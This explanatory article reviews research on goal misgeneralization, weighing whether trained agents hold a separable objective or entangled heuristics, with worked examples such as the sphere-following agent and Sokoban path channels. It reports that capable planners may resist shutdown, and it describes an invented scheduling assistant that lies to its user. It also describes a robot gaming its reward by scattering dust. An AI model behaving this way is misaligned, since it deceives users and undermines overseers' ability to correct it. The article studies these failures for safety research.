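# What separable and entangled learned objectives predict outside the training distribution

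## Why unfamiliar situations show what a system learned to pursue

Goal misgeneralization is a failure in which a trained AI system stays competent in circumstances unlike those of its training but appears to pursue something other than what its designers intended. Much of the research on it concerns reinforcement learning, in which a program acts and receives a numerical score, called the reward, and a learning algorithm adjusts the program to make high-scoring actions more likely. Researchers disagree about what this training produces inside the program. It may be a goal separate from the skills that serve it, or a large collection of habits in which goal and skill are mixed together. Both can produce exactly the same behavior in training but should produce different behavior when conditions change, so researchers test trained systems in situations that the training never covered.

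### How reward shapes a policy

Training produces a policy, in this case a neural network, that maps what a system observes to what it does. The network's parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its behavior, start out random, so its actions are more or less random too. Some of those actions happen to lead to reward. The algorithm then adjusts the parameters to make similar actions more likely in similar situations, and repeats this a very large number of times.

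Alex Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* says that reward "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent". In its example, reward for picking up trash strengthens the network's routines for recognizing trash, seeking it, and putting it away. People dispute the essay's larger conclusion, that trained systems will not come to value reward primarily for its own sake, but the mechanism does not depend on it. The training algorithm works from actions and their scores and never writes a goal into the network. Two networks that act alike in training therefore score alike, even if they work differently inside.

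### An agent that followed the wrong guide

In *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission*, Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2023) trained an agent in GoalCycle3D, a simulated world where it must cross bumpy ground and obstacles to enter a set of spheres in a particular cyclic order. The agent gains 1 point for each sphere it enters in the right order and loses 1 for a wrong one. It is not told the order, which changes at the start of every episode along with the spheres' positions. With five spheres, a random guess at the order is right one time in twelve, so the team added a scripted bot that visited the spheres correctly, and made the bot vanish and return at random during episodes. Following the bot earned no points in itself, but an extra training signal trained the network to predict the bot's position. Without that signal, the network treated the bot as noise. The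 trained agent follows the bot, memorizes the route and continues alone after the bot disappears.

In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) paired this agent with an "anti-expert", a bot that visits the spheres in a wrong order. The agent skilfully followed the bot, incurring penalty after penalty. It scored far below a random policy, even though its input includes its past rewards, which it could in principle have used to notice the mistake and start exploring. In their own tests, Bhoopchand and colleagues saw the agent keep repeating a wrong route after the bot had left. They thought this unsurprising, since the agent had only met near-perfect experts.

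Shah and colleagues also tried a cruder change on the same agent, flipping its view vertically. The agent moved to a spot near the top of the map and got stuck there.

Both experiments are distribution shifts, meaning that the system meets situations unlike those it was trained on ("off-distribution" situations). The flipped view caused a capability failure, in which the system stops doing anything competent. The anti-expert caused goal misgeneralization. The agent still found its way round obstacles and tracked a moving partner, but it used these skills to pursue the wrong goal. The intended goal, which the designers wanted the reward to teach, was to visit the spheres in the right order. The agent instead pursued a proxy goal, following its partner, which had coincided with the intended goal in training. This led to a worse score than incompetence would have, since an agent that does nothing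 or wanders about usually scores 0 or 1, while the agent following the anti-expert scored well below zero.

A system that does badly in a new setting may be pursuing the wrong goal, or it may simply be unable to do better. Shah and colleagues count a system as capable of a task if a little further tuning would make it do the task well, a definition they call provisional. For goal misgeneralization, the system must be capable of the intended task in the new setting, and its behavior without that tuning must fit some other goal and not the intended one. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter definition, in which the policy must be optimal for some other goal off-distribution while doing very poorly on the intended one. Few real networks are optimal at anything, so the looser definition is more useful for experiments. Under both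 definitions, "pursuing" a goal means only that the system behaves as if it had that goal, whether or not the network stores one.

The reward in the sphere world was correct throughout, so a faulty reward did not cause this. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the term goal misspecification for cases in which a developer or user gives the system an imperfect stand-in for the real aim. In one such case, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were correct, but did not make the answers more accurate.

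### Why training leaves the goal open

As long as the partner bot followed the right order, "visit the spheres in the right order" and "go where the partner goes, then repeat the route" led to much the same movements and reward, so training did little to favor one over the other. According to Shah and colleagues, which one a network learns depends on chance, such as its random starting parameters, and on inductive biases, the kinds of solution that a given network and algorithm tend toward.

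In their toy example, an assistant learns to book flights from Alice's past choices. It scores each flight with a weighted sum of three features: cost, number of stops, and whether it flies at night. Alice's own weights are −1, −5 and −3, so she dislikes all three features and stops most of all. In both training examples, she takes a non-stop night flight over alternatives with one stop, some of them cheaper and some by day. Many sets of weights reproduce those two choices, including the assistant's 1, −5 and 2, which give a flight a higher score if it costs more or flies at night. The next choice is between a non-stop day flight at a price of 4 and a non-stop night flight at 8. Alice's weights give −4 and −11, so she would fly by day. The assistant's weights give 4 and 10, so it books the night flight. The number of stops decided both training choices, so those choices barely constrained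 the weights on cost and night flying.

Researchers who infer goals from behavior face a general form of this obstacle. In a fixed environment, infinitely many reward functions can fit one observed policy, as Amin and Singh (2016) explain in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Some of that ambiguity is trivial, since a constant reward makes every policy optimal and doubling all the rewards doesn't change which policies are optimal. More seriously, two substantively different rewards may both make the observed behavior optimal. Observing the system in new environments can help resolve this ambiguity. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) proved that, for an idealized agent whose choices are partly random, behavior in sufficiently different environments determines the reward up to a constant.

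Variety in training helps too, but a little of it may not be enough. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, call a situation distinguishing when a policy that is best for the proxy goal can score badly on the intended one. Suppose that a fraction α of the training situations are distinguishing and that scores run from 0 to 1. A policy that always pursues the proxy goal loses at most 1 in the distinguishing situations and nothing elsewhere, so its average shortfall is at most α. If α is no larger than ε, training that accepts any policy with an average score within ε of the best will accept this one. A few anti-experts among thousands of reliable bots might therefore make no difference. Their theorem shows only that this can happen, and how often it does depends again on inductive biases.

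The sphere agent's behavior in training would also fit a set of habits without any goal: steering toward the partner when it is in view, retracing the last route when the partner vanishes, and jumping when an obstacle comes near. Each habit would have preceded reward often enough for the algorithm to strengthen it.

Odd behavior outside the training distribution can come from a system's beliefs rather than from a wrong goal. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) describes a medical AI that has learned the exact effects of two treatments and has instructions to maximize one measured outcome. Its operators consider using it for patients who also take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at a set level. Two different internal models of how blood pressure relates to the disease fit everything anyone has observed, yet they favor opposite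 treatments for the same goal. The paper proves that a competent agent's past behavior can sometimes rule out certain decisions in a new environment, but in the medical example it rules out neither treatment.

### Two pictures of the inside

In one picture, the network has a separable objective, meaning that it represents a goal separately from the planning and knowledge that serve it, so either could change without the other. General search, a planning process that could serve many different goals, then compares possible actions by their expected results and picks those that suit the current goal.

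The rival view is that the system learned entangled heuristics, which are many tendencies triggered by particular situations. Nobody could cleanly separate what such a system seeks from how it seeks it. On this view, behavior that seems to pursue a single goal is the joint effect of tendencies that happened to work well together in training.

These are claims about internal structure, but the evidence is mostly behavior. A planner whose objective is to stay with its partner would follow the anti-expert, and so would an agent with only a habit of steering toward the partner. Internal evidence can be ambiguous too. In the sphere agent's memory, Bhoopchand and colleagues found one neuron that registers whether the expert is present and another that fires while the agent is inside a sphere, but either a planner or a bundle of habits could use both facts. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the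 Beholder* (2025) discusses both the behavioral approach and the search for internal states that correspond to goals, and argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. That may well be right about goal-directedness in general, but the two accounts predict different behavior in particular new situations, and an experimenter can test those predictions without first settling what a goal is.

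Three patterns in off-distribution behavior would be evidence for entangled heuristics. One is context-dependence, where the apparent goal changes with features of the situation that would be irrelevant to a single fixed goal. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) reports a possible example. Language-model agents in a simulated stock-trading task generally kept to their goal, but many drifted from it when the researchers started them with a weaker agent's record of past actions. This result is ambiguous, because the agents might have treated the record as evidence about what the user wanted.

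Another sign is fragmentary behavior, in which competent actions serve no single goal. For example, the sphere agent might vault its obstacles neatly and then circle an empty patch of ground. Checking whether recognizable skills survive helps distinguish this behavior from a plain capability failure, which is easy to confuse with it.

Finally, a system may undermine what it was otherwise pursuing. Suppose the sphere agent, halfway round a correct, memorized route, broke off to follow any bot it saw. A planner that compared results would not normally abandon the route. It might do so if it planned badly or if its goal were stranger than anyone had guessed, so a single incident is weak evidence, and a pattern across varied situations is stronger evidence.

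### What hangs on the answer

An AI may fail by consistently pursuing a wrong goal, or by making errors that further no goal. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) call an AI that fails in the second way a "hot mess". They distinguish the two by running a model on the same task many times and splitting its error into bias, the part that recurs, and variance, the part that differs from run to run. They compare failures dominated by variance to industrial accidents.

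A system that competently pursues the wrong goal is also dangerous because it uses its skills against whoever tries to correct it. Shah and colleagues imagine a scheduling assistant that was meant to learn to arrange meetings wherever its user preferred, but instead learned, before the COVID-19 pandemic, to book restaurant tables. During the pandemic, the user asks for a video call. In their invented dialogue, the assistant argues for the restaurant and falsely tells her that vaccinated people cannot catch the disease. An assistant that only had a habit of suggesting restaurants would suggest one and then probably set up the call.

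Stable wrong goals and inconsistent behavior also require different tests. To detect a stable wrong goal, a tester needs situations in which the intended goal and the proxy goal call for different actions. One well-chosen situation can expose an error that will recur wherever the two goals diverge, while repeating a familiar task exposes nothing. An inconsistent system needs repeated tests, because a single good run conceals the spread of outcomes. Hägele and colleagues note that running the task again also often repairs the error.

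Entangled heuristics can still produce consistent errors, though. A habit can misfire the same way every time, as steering toward the partner would, and such an error counts as bias. A tester cannot distinguish such a system from a planner with the wrong goal by repeating one task, and has to vary the situation too.

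## The case for a separable objective, and what it predicts

Much writing about the dangers of advanced AI treats a system as having a goal and working out how to reach it. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, points out that this suggests a system with two parts. A "goal slot" holds whatever the system is after, and a "goal-pursuing engine" supplies knowledge of the world, reasoning from ends to means, and other skills. People comparing possible AIs with different goals usually hold the engine constant and vary the goal. Carlsmith calls a system that is actually built this way "clean" in its goal-directedness, as opposed to "messy", and leaves open whether neural networks will turn out to be clean or messy.

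In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) explain in detail why training might produce something like a separable objective. They call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on a function it explicitly represents. Whether a system is an optimizer therefore depends on its internal structure. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it does no searching itself because its designer already searched for a good design. Similarly, a network can score well without searching, because the training algorithm searched through its parameters. If the trained network also runs its own search, Hubinger and colleagues call it a mesa-optimizer and the function it uses its mesa-objective. The mesa-objective is whatever function happened to produce good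 behavior in training. It counts as separable if the same search could run just as well on a different function.

### Why varied tasks favor planning

The argument starts from the range of situations a system has to handle. A few simple rules are enough to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so training need not produce a planner. Chess has far too many positions for such rules to be enough. When Hubinger and colleagues wrote, the best programs for chess, Go and shogi combined learned judgment with a hand-coded search through possible moves.

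They capture the difference in a toy model, which measures optimization in bits. One bit halves the set of policies still under consideration. Training has P bits to spend, and the system will face N kinds of situation, each calling for entirely different behavior. Training has to divide any bits it spends on ready-made responses among all N situations. It can instead spend f(x) bits on building a search, which then contributes x bits of its own in whatever situation comes up. The total for each situation is

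(P − f(x)) / N + x

and the model assumes that training settles on the x that makes this largest. An extra bit of search is worth building as long as it costs fewer than N bits of training. Suppose, purely for illustration, that P is 400 and that x bits of search cost x² bits to build. With 4 situations, ready-made responses alone give 100 bits per situation, and the best mixture gives 101, so search hardly matters. With 100 situations, ready-made responses give 4 bits each, while spending the whole budget on search gives 20.

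The argument depends heavily on the premise that nothing learned for one situation helps in another. But a habit of steering around obstacles is useful in almost every situation, and the more such habits there are, the smaller N effectively becomes.

Hubinger and colleagues also argue from simplicity. Listing every turn through a long maze takes much more information than stating a general method for solving mazes. A learning algorithm with a strong enough bias toward short descriptions might therefore arrive at the general method even if it trained on only one maze.

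They also describe pressures against learning to search. If training penalizes computing time, it favors answers worked out in advance. Training also improves a network in small steps, which may never produce a complete search procedure if a partial one is useless. Carlsmith thinks the demand for generality is among the strongest reasons to expect flexible reasoning in AI, but notes that a bond trader with good rules of thumb will often beat one who reasons through every trade. The same rules might fail in cryptocurrency trading. A planner has the advantage in unfamiliar situations because it can work out a response on the spot, whereas ready-made responses stay the same until further training changes them.

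### From a planner to a replaceable goal

Planning means comparing the results of possible actions, which requires a standard as well as predictions. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) distinguishes descriptive world models, which predict how a situation will change in response to actions, from normative planners, which choose actions to serve an objective. Different planners can use the same world model, and some video models predict what comes next without a planner. So a network that plans must get its standard from somewhere other than its world model, either from its input, such as a user's instruction, or from its own parameters.

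A further claim is that the standard could change while the skill stayed the same. Carlsmith supports this by pointing to people, who can often make a decent first attempt at an unfamiliar task by reasoning about it. They must have some reasoning ability that they can apply to new purposes, and an AI that matched them across varied tasks would presumably need one too.

Perhaps the most persuasive reason to expect a separable objective is that planning involves subgoals. Someone taking a flight has to find their passport and then get to the airport. A planner that breaks problems up like this runs a search on each piece, with a different target each time. Learning a separate search for every possible target would be wasteful, so the planner learns a search that takes the target as an input. Much of the guidance for the search can also be independent of the target. In a maze, for example, the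 straight-line distance to the destination is a rough guide to how far away it is, whichever square is chosen. If the planner can switch targets between subproblems, then changing the outermost target, which all the subgoals serve, should redirect the whole system and leave its skill intact.

On this account, the system follows one rule: choose the action whose expected result scores highest on one fixed function. Write s for the present situation, P(s′ | s, a) for the system's estimate of the probability that action a leads to result s′, and U for the function. The system then chooses the a that maximizes

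Σ P(s′ | s, a) · U(s′)

where the sum runs over the possible results, including what they make possible later. Hubinger and colleagues state a similar rule for whole policies and set it inside another, in which training picks the parameters whose policy earns the most reward. A new situation changes s, and may change the system's estimates, but it leaves U alone.

### What the rule predicts in unfamiliar situations

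The most direct prediction is that the agent will pursue the same wrong goal in every context. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that earns reward for reaching doors and is trained in mazes where every door is red. If U gives a high score to reaching something red, the agent will pass blue doors on its way to red objects. It should do so in mazes of any size and from any starting point, as long as it can still find its way. A feature that affects neither U nor the results of actions should not change its behavior.

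A planner should also find new routes when circumstances change. Another of their examples is a cleaning robot whose U measures the amount of dust in its vacuum cleaner. In training, the easiest source of dust is the floor, so the robot cleans well. Later it finds a potted plant and vacuums up the soil, because soil scores well on U and not out of habit. The same flexibility should help it get around a new obstacle between it and the dust.

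Some of these routes will include steps that training never rewarded. A robot whose U counts how often it sweeps a dusty floor would, given the chance, scatter the dust so that it could sweep again. Other such steps would be useful for almost any goal. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) cites earlier work which found that in fully observable environments, most reward functions have an optimal policy that keeps options open and stays alive. A capable planner might therefore resist being switched off even if training never rewarded resistance. Real systems aren't optimal, and training doesn't draw their goals at random from all possible functions, so this finding is a reason for concern but far from a forecast.

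The rule also predicts that skill will survive the shift. In the short note *2-D Robustness*, Mikulik (2019) argues against using a single scale to measure how well a system copes with new situations, because capability failure and goal misgeneralization would both score low. Mikulik proposes two axes instead, roughly capabilities and alignment. More robust capabilities are then good only if the alignment is equally robust, and for some systems total confusion would be preferable to competent pursuit of the wrong goal. If the objective is separable, the dangerous combination of robust capabilities and less robust alignment should be common, because practice in many situations strengthens the engine for all of them, while the reward may still leave U undetermined.

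Mikulik concedes that the two axes have no obvious measure. One reader suggested inferring a goal from the system's behavior in the new setting, then counting the training steps a fresh system needs to pursue that goal equally well. Another pointed out that anyone who treats a poor planner as a perfect one will infer a goal the planner doesn't have. Further tuning, which Shah and colleagues use to define capability, supplies some of the missing information, but the axes are independent only to the extent that a system's goal and skill are independent.

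Finally, the system should be easy to retarget. A small edit to the part of the network that represents the goal should change what the system pursues in every situation, and it should pursue the new goal about as skilfully as the old one. Researchers have since tried such edits on a maze-solving network.

Carlsmith also considers the expectation that once a model is aimed at whatever earns reward, further training should improve its skills and leave its goals unchanged. He imagines an altruist who agrees to stack bricks for a million years in return for a fortune to give away, while a machine adjusts the altruist's brain after each success or failure. If goals and skills were separate, the altruist would become superb at stacking bricks and keep the same goals. Carlsmith finds it quite plausible that the altruist would instead come to love good brickwork for its own sake.

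### Does generality guarantee a separate goal?

A theorem about general agents might seem to settle the matter. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that an agent able to reach a wide enough range of goals must have learned to predict its environment. Their agent takes in the history so far and a goal, and puts out an action. A goal is a sequence of up to n subgoals, or a choice between such sequences. The agent must achieve each goal with at least 1 − δ times the best possible probability. Let p be the true probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. Anyone who can query the agent can then estimate p with an error of at most

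√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If an agent always performs optimally (δ = 0) and p is 0.5, the error is at most 0.1 when n is 51 and at most 0.01 when n is 5,001.

The proof uses either-or goals. The agent has to try the action many times, and it succeeds if it either opens with one move and then gets the outcome at most k times, or opens with another move and gets it more than k times. A competent agent opens with the move that belongs to the more likely alternative. We can therefore estimate how often the outcome occurs from the value of k at which the agent's opening move changes.

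The experimenter supplies the goal throughout. Richens and colleagues contrast their result with inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the goal from a policy and a world model, whereas they infer the world model from a policy and its goal. The theorem therefore doesn't show whether a network trained on one reward has stored a goal of its own, separately or otherwise. It also doesn't show that the agent plans. A table listing a good action for every history and goal would meet the conditions, though it has no separate component for the goal and none for planning. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and see only part of their environment, but the goal still comes from outside. These results do support the claim that an agent with many goals has knowledge that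 a planner could use for any of them.

More direct evidence comes from inside a network. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) analyzes a network that learned from reward to play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and cannot pull them. Sets of units called path channels mark the direction in which a box or the player will later move from each square. The network extends these paths forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. When a path runs into an obstacle, a negative signal travels back along it and erases it. When two paths compete, the stronger suppresses the weaker. Clearing the memory of 37 randomly chosen path channels lowered the solve rate by 41%, while clearing the 37 non-path channels lowered it by 10.5%.

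Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that mesa-optimizers exist. Their evidence that the network plans is strong, but their evidence that it has a separate goal is weaker. Training deducted 0.1 points for each step, and the network learned to prefer short paths, but its path channels don't represent length. The network usually takes the shorter path because paths grow only a few squares at a time and the shorter one connects first. The researchers used this to make the network take the longer of two paths. A network can therefore search without keeping everything it pursues in one replaceable function. This network's preference for short paths is part of how it plans, so editing what counts as a target would presumably leave that preference in place.

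Limits on computing time make this mixing more likely. A system that can't compare every possible plan might think of ten and pick the best. The hard part is thinking of the ten, and training will have tuned that process to the old goal, so a new U would only choose among plans made for the old one. The argument from subgoals also has a gap. It gives a reason to expect a search that accepts many targets, but a collection of habits could still choose each target. Such a system would plan well within each task but have no fixed function over all of them.

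### What would count against a separable objective

Hubinger and colleagues assume that search is enough to produce coherent objectives, and acknowledge that this needs more study. Testing the assumption requires restricting the choice of U, because any behavior maximizes some function. A bottle cap, for example, maximizes the function that gives 1 for doing what the bottle cap does and 0 for anything else. The separable account makes real predictions only if the experimenter names a fairly simple U in advance and doesn't add exceptions afterwards.

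Given such a U, the account would be weakened if the red-seeking agent ignored red objects whenever the walls changed color, or if a dust-collecting robot gave up when furniture blocked its usual path, even though it could see another path and had the skill to take it. Failed retargeting would also weaken the account, if careful edits to the apparent goal either destroyed the system's competence or changed its behavior in only a few contexts.

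Beliefs complicate such tests, as with the medical AI. Hubinger and colleagues describe a cleaning robot whose goal is to minimize the amount of stuff in existence, and which wrongly believes that cleaning destroys dirt. If it learns that it doesn't, it will stop cleaning, even though its goal hasn't changed.

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, move through grids toward a goal square specified in the prompt. Rotating or reflecting the grids did not significantly change its performance. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run, as a planner should. The team also trained a decoder to read the model's map of the grid from its internal activity. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were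 right on the decoded map, so many apparent lapses may have been mistakes about the layout.

The team then removed the door but left the key, which now had no use. The model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went toward it. A function that scored only arrival at the goal square would not explain these detours, since the model could see the whole grid. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association sometimes competed with the goal in the prompt. The model still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, so one fixed function describes most of its behavior but not its consistent tendency to move toward keys.

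## The case for entangled heuristics, and what it predicts

The model's detours toward a useless key look like a habit that outlived its purpose. According to shard theory, which AI researchers Alex Turner and Quintin Pope developed in 2022, reinforcement learning ordinarily produces such habits, and a trained policy consists largely of them. A "shard" is a set of computations in the network that become active in certain situations and that helped bring about a certain kind of reward during training. Turner and Pope meant the theory to cover people too. For instance, they speak of a person's "donut shard" because few people would list donuts among their values.

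### What reward strengthens

The argument depends on how reward strengthens actions in particular kinds of situation. *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims*, an essay assessing the theory, compares the result to a forest. The trunk of each tree consists of actions that lead directly to reward. Training also strengthens actions that lead to situations where those actions are possible. These form branches, and further branches grow from them in the same way. At the tip of a long branch, the agent only needs a tendency to take the next step and doesn't have to represent the reward. The agent may come to do for its own sake something that once mattered only for what it led to.

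Turner and Pope give a similar example of a baby and a pouch of juice. Reward first strengthens the baby's reflex to grab a pouch it can see. Later the juice is behind the baby, who happens to turn around, sees it and grabs it. The turn came just before the reward, so the baby becomes more likely to turn whenever it believes there is juice behind it. After many such episodes, the baby begins to plan crudely, favoring a movement because it predicts that the movement will bring juice into view. Its knowledge, skill and desire have developed together, and nothing in the process separates them.

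It is harder to see how the same process would build a separate search. *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims* asks how the algorithm would improve a search procedure instead of accumulating responses to particular situations, and how it would select the few outcomes the search aims for. The Sokoban network is a partial answer, since training it on reward did produce planning. But its preference for short paths was part of how it planned, which fits shard theory quite well.

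The theory also draws on evidence about people. In a 2023 interview on the podcast AXRP, Pope argued that brains and language models learn in much the same way, mostly by predicting what they will sense or read next, and to a small extent from reward. People seem to acquire many of their values this way within their lifetimes. For example, they treasure photographs, which didn't exist while the human brain was evolving. If the learning process is similar, an AI might also end up with many wants that depend on circumstances. The comparison is suggestive at best, because evolution may have given the brain learning biases that are hard to reproduce in a machine.

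### Where values and skills mix

Carlsmith draws a similar picture from everyday behavior. Someone may not want a cookie until they walk past the jar, and then take one without deciding to. Someone else lives by the rule that honesty is the best policy and never calculates whether a particular lie would benefit them. It is hard to say whether that person's honesty is a final goal, a means to other goals or a belief about what works. In messy goal-directedness, such lines are hard to draw throughout the system. Carlsmith admits to not being fully clear about the distinction between clean and messy goal-directedness, since even the cleanest planner consists of small computations that pursue nothing by themselves.

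Carlsmith illustrates this with two equally intelligent and physically fit people, Bob and Fred, who apply to work on a factory farm. Bob is a soft-hearted animal rights advocate who wants to donate his wages to animal welfare. Fred doesn't care about the animals or the money, but he loves doing the tasks of factory farming as efficiently as possible. If goals and skills were separate, Bob could apply the same skills as Fred and do the job just as well. Carlsmith expects Fred to do it better, because Bob would push the animals into their cages less violently and be distracted by horror and disgust. Bob's compassion affects what he notices and how he handles the animals, as well as what he ultimately wants, so he can't set it aside while he works.

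People can often work well toward ends they don't care about, like the spies Carlsmith mentions who serve in governments they despise. So goals and skills are mixed to varying degrees. Where they are heavily mixed, changing a stored goal would not be enough to turn Bob into Fred. Training would also have to change his attention, tastes and emotional reactions. Carlsmith similarly concludes that a tiny adjustment to a messy network's goal probably wouldn't redirect all its skills at once.

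In Pope's account of planning, such mixing could happen because people's values influence which plans come to mind, before they compare those plans and prefer some to others. Someone who wants their mother out of a burning building thinks first of firefighters rescuing her, not of an explosion that throws her body clear, though that would also get her out. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Pope for AXRP, objected that people also think first of whatever is easy or familiar, which has little to do with values. Pope replied that values are different partly because people, and those around them, endorse keeping them. That makes values harder to locate in the brain, but it supports the claim that they aren't a separate component. Pope also doubts, though not very strongly, that anyone could align a system to an arbitrary goal.

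### The picture as a rule

*Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims* describes a simple version of the theory in which a situation activates several computations, each runs largely independently, and the network adds up their outputs. Write wᵢ(s) for how strongly situation s triggers tendency i, and bᵢ(a) for how much that tendency favors action a. The total score of an action is then

Σ wᵢ(s) · bᵢ(a)

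where the sum runs over all the learned tendencies. A standard function called the softmax turns these scores into probabilities. An action that scores one point more than another is about 2.7 times as likely.

Suppose the sphere agent comes to a fork where its partner has gone left and the route it remembers leads right. When the partner is in plain view, the tendency to follow adds 2 to the score for left, and the tendency to retrace the route adds 1 to the score for right. The agent goes left 73% of the time. If the partner is half hidden and the tendency to follow adds only 1, the scores tie and the agent goes each way equally often. If the partner is out of sight, following adds nothing and the agent goes right 73% of the time. The order of the spheres and the rewards are the same in all three cases, but the agent would seem to have changed its goal.

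The sum can also be highest for an action that no single tendency scores highest. If one tendency gives 2 points to "left", another gives 2 points to "right", and each gives 1.5 to "straight ahead", then going straight ahead scores 3. The agent does it 58% of the time, even if a wall is in the way.

### Weighing consequences without a fixed objective

Turner thinks that agents made of shards can be very good at weighing the consequences of their actions, but he doubts that they search for whatever best serves one objective that stays fixed across situations.

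The rule can accommodate this. Let each tendency attach a value vᵢ(s′) to each possible result s′, and let it favor an action according to the value it expects. The total score becomes

Σ P(s′ | s, a) · Uₛ(s′), where Uₛ(s′) = Σ wᵢ(s) · vᵢ(s′)

This is the planner's formula except that U now depends on the current situation s. If the weights never change, Uₛ is the same everywhere, and the system has one fixed objective with several parts. Trading speed against safety is therefore not evidence for shards, because a planner could value both. The two accounts differ on whether the weights shift with cues that don't affect the results.

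Turner believes human values are entangled with the situations in which people learned them. He suggests that you probably care more about your friend Bill when you can see him, because you mostly learned to care about people while physically around them. A fixed objective that included Bill's welfare would give it the same weight whether or not you could see him.

### What the rule predicts

An agent's apparent goal should change with cues, and its training history should indicate which cues matter. A tendency should be strongest in situations like those where reward strengthened it. To forecast an agent's behavior, a shard theorist therefore asks where the agent was rewarded during training and what it could observe at the time. Turner made such forecasts about a maze-solving network before anyone had examined its internals.

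When several tendencies are active at once, they should blend or compete. The agent's choices should shift gradually as a cue fades, and be least predictable when the tendencies are about equally strong. A slightly random planner also wavers, but only between options it expects to turn out about equally well. Turner and Pope expect training to remove the worst wavering, since an agent that keeps turning back and forth earns less reward. But training can only do this in the situations it includes, so unfamiliar combinations of familiar cues are a good place to look for wavering.

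Skill and motive should often fail together. If the sphere agent learned to jump obstacles as part of following its partner, it may jump them badly when it has no partner to follow. This could easily look like a capability failure. One way to check is to bring the partner back without changing the obstacles. If the agent then jumps well again, its skill was tied to following the partner.

The rule also predicts that retargeting will only partly work. An edit that weakens one tendency should change behavior only where that tendency had a substantial influence, and should leave the others unchanged. If the tendency included a skill, the edit may also damage that skill.

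### Habits that defeat their purpose

A tendency can also operate even when it undermines the system's other goals. The standard example is the digger wasp Sphex. The wasp paralyzes a cricket, drags it to the entrance of her burrow, goes inside to inspect the burrow, then comes out and pulls the cricket in. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches away during the inspection, she drags it back to the entrance and inspects the burrow again. In the well-known version of the story, she did this forty times without ever pulling the cricket straight in. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for mechanical behavior that only seems intelligent.

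Carlsmith calls a system sphexish if its apparent pursuit of a goal comes from brittle heuristics that stop serving the goal when the system's circumstances change slightly. He treats this as a spectrum and suspects that people are somewhere in the middle. AlphaStar, a program trained to play the video game StarCraft, adapts to some changes in ways that reliably help it win, but he considers it quite sphexish in other respects.

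The Sphex wasp is less rigid than the anecdote about her suggests. *The Sphex story* (Keijzer, 2013) traces the anecdote to the French naturalist Henri Fabre, who published it in 1879. Fabre did move one wasp's cricket forty times, and the other wasps he tested in that colony were just as stubborn. But in another colony of the same species, the wasps soon began to drag the cricket straight in, the first of them after two or three trials. Later experimenters also got mixed results, and Keijzer notes that a wasp can have practical reasons for repeating the visit. Experimenters could easily make the same mistakes with networks. One trained network may be rigid where another from the same training setup is not, and an action that looks pointless may have a use the experimenter missed.

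In terms of the rule, a cricket at the entrance strongly triggers an inspection, and a recent inspection does little to weaken the trigger. Training can also create pointless habits by accident. If an agent does something useless shortly before it earns a reward, the algorithm will probably strengthen the useless action along with the useful one. A planner might also repeat a check if it thought something could have changed since the last one. So repetition is better evidence of a habit when we can show that the system has the information that makes the check unnecessary.

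### Is the theory too vague to test?

Readers of Turner and Pope's essays repeatedly asked for more precision. One complained that the theory relied on undefined words such as "motivations", and that nothing seemed to rule out treating each shard as a small agent with its own utility function. Another asked for falsifiable predictions and was told that the best place to attack the theory was its assumptions, such as that the brain does reinforcement learning. The reply included a concession that the theory doesn't exclude large classes of values or actions.

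*Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims* also argues that when the theory is applied to AI trained by reinforcement learning, "shard" is just a name for certain computations in the network, and the name predicts nothing. Nor does it cover everything that training strengthens, because a shard must by definition have been useful, and some of the strengthened actions were useless. According to the essay, Turner has said that calling shard theory a theory may have been a mistake.

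The problem is serious because the sum above can reproduce any behavior if it includes a separate tendency for every situation, just as any behavior maximizes some function. Here too, the experimenter has to name a small number of tendencies and their triggers in advance, preferably by working them out from the training record. Turner's defense is that the intuitions behind his forecasts are informal but the forecasts are not, since anyone can check whether an agent sometimes seeks a certain object and at other times heads for a certain place. That is a fair defense of individual forecasts, but a wrong forecast would do the theory little damage, because its supporters could always conclude that they had misjudged which tendencies the training had strengthened.

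The theory's scope is uncertain too. It fits best where training directly adjusts the probabilities of actions. The idea that a policy only carries out strengthened responses is less convincing for systems such as DeepMind's MuZero, which search for actions with high predicted value.

### The missing middle

The AI researcher Richard Ngo instead complains that shard theory mostly restates what many skeptics of deep learning already assume, that networks are just sets of heuristics. In his view, it neglects the most interesting question, which is how goal-directed subagents, parts of a system that pursue their own ends, could arise from simple heuristics. Turner and Pope estimated that most shards are optimizers only to the extent that a bacterium or a thermostat is. But heuristics can combine into larger units, and those into still larger ones, with each level more goal-directed than the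 one below.

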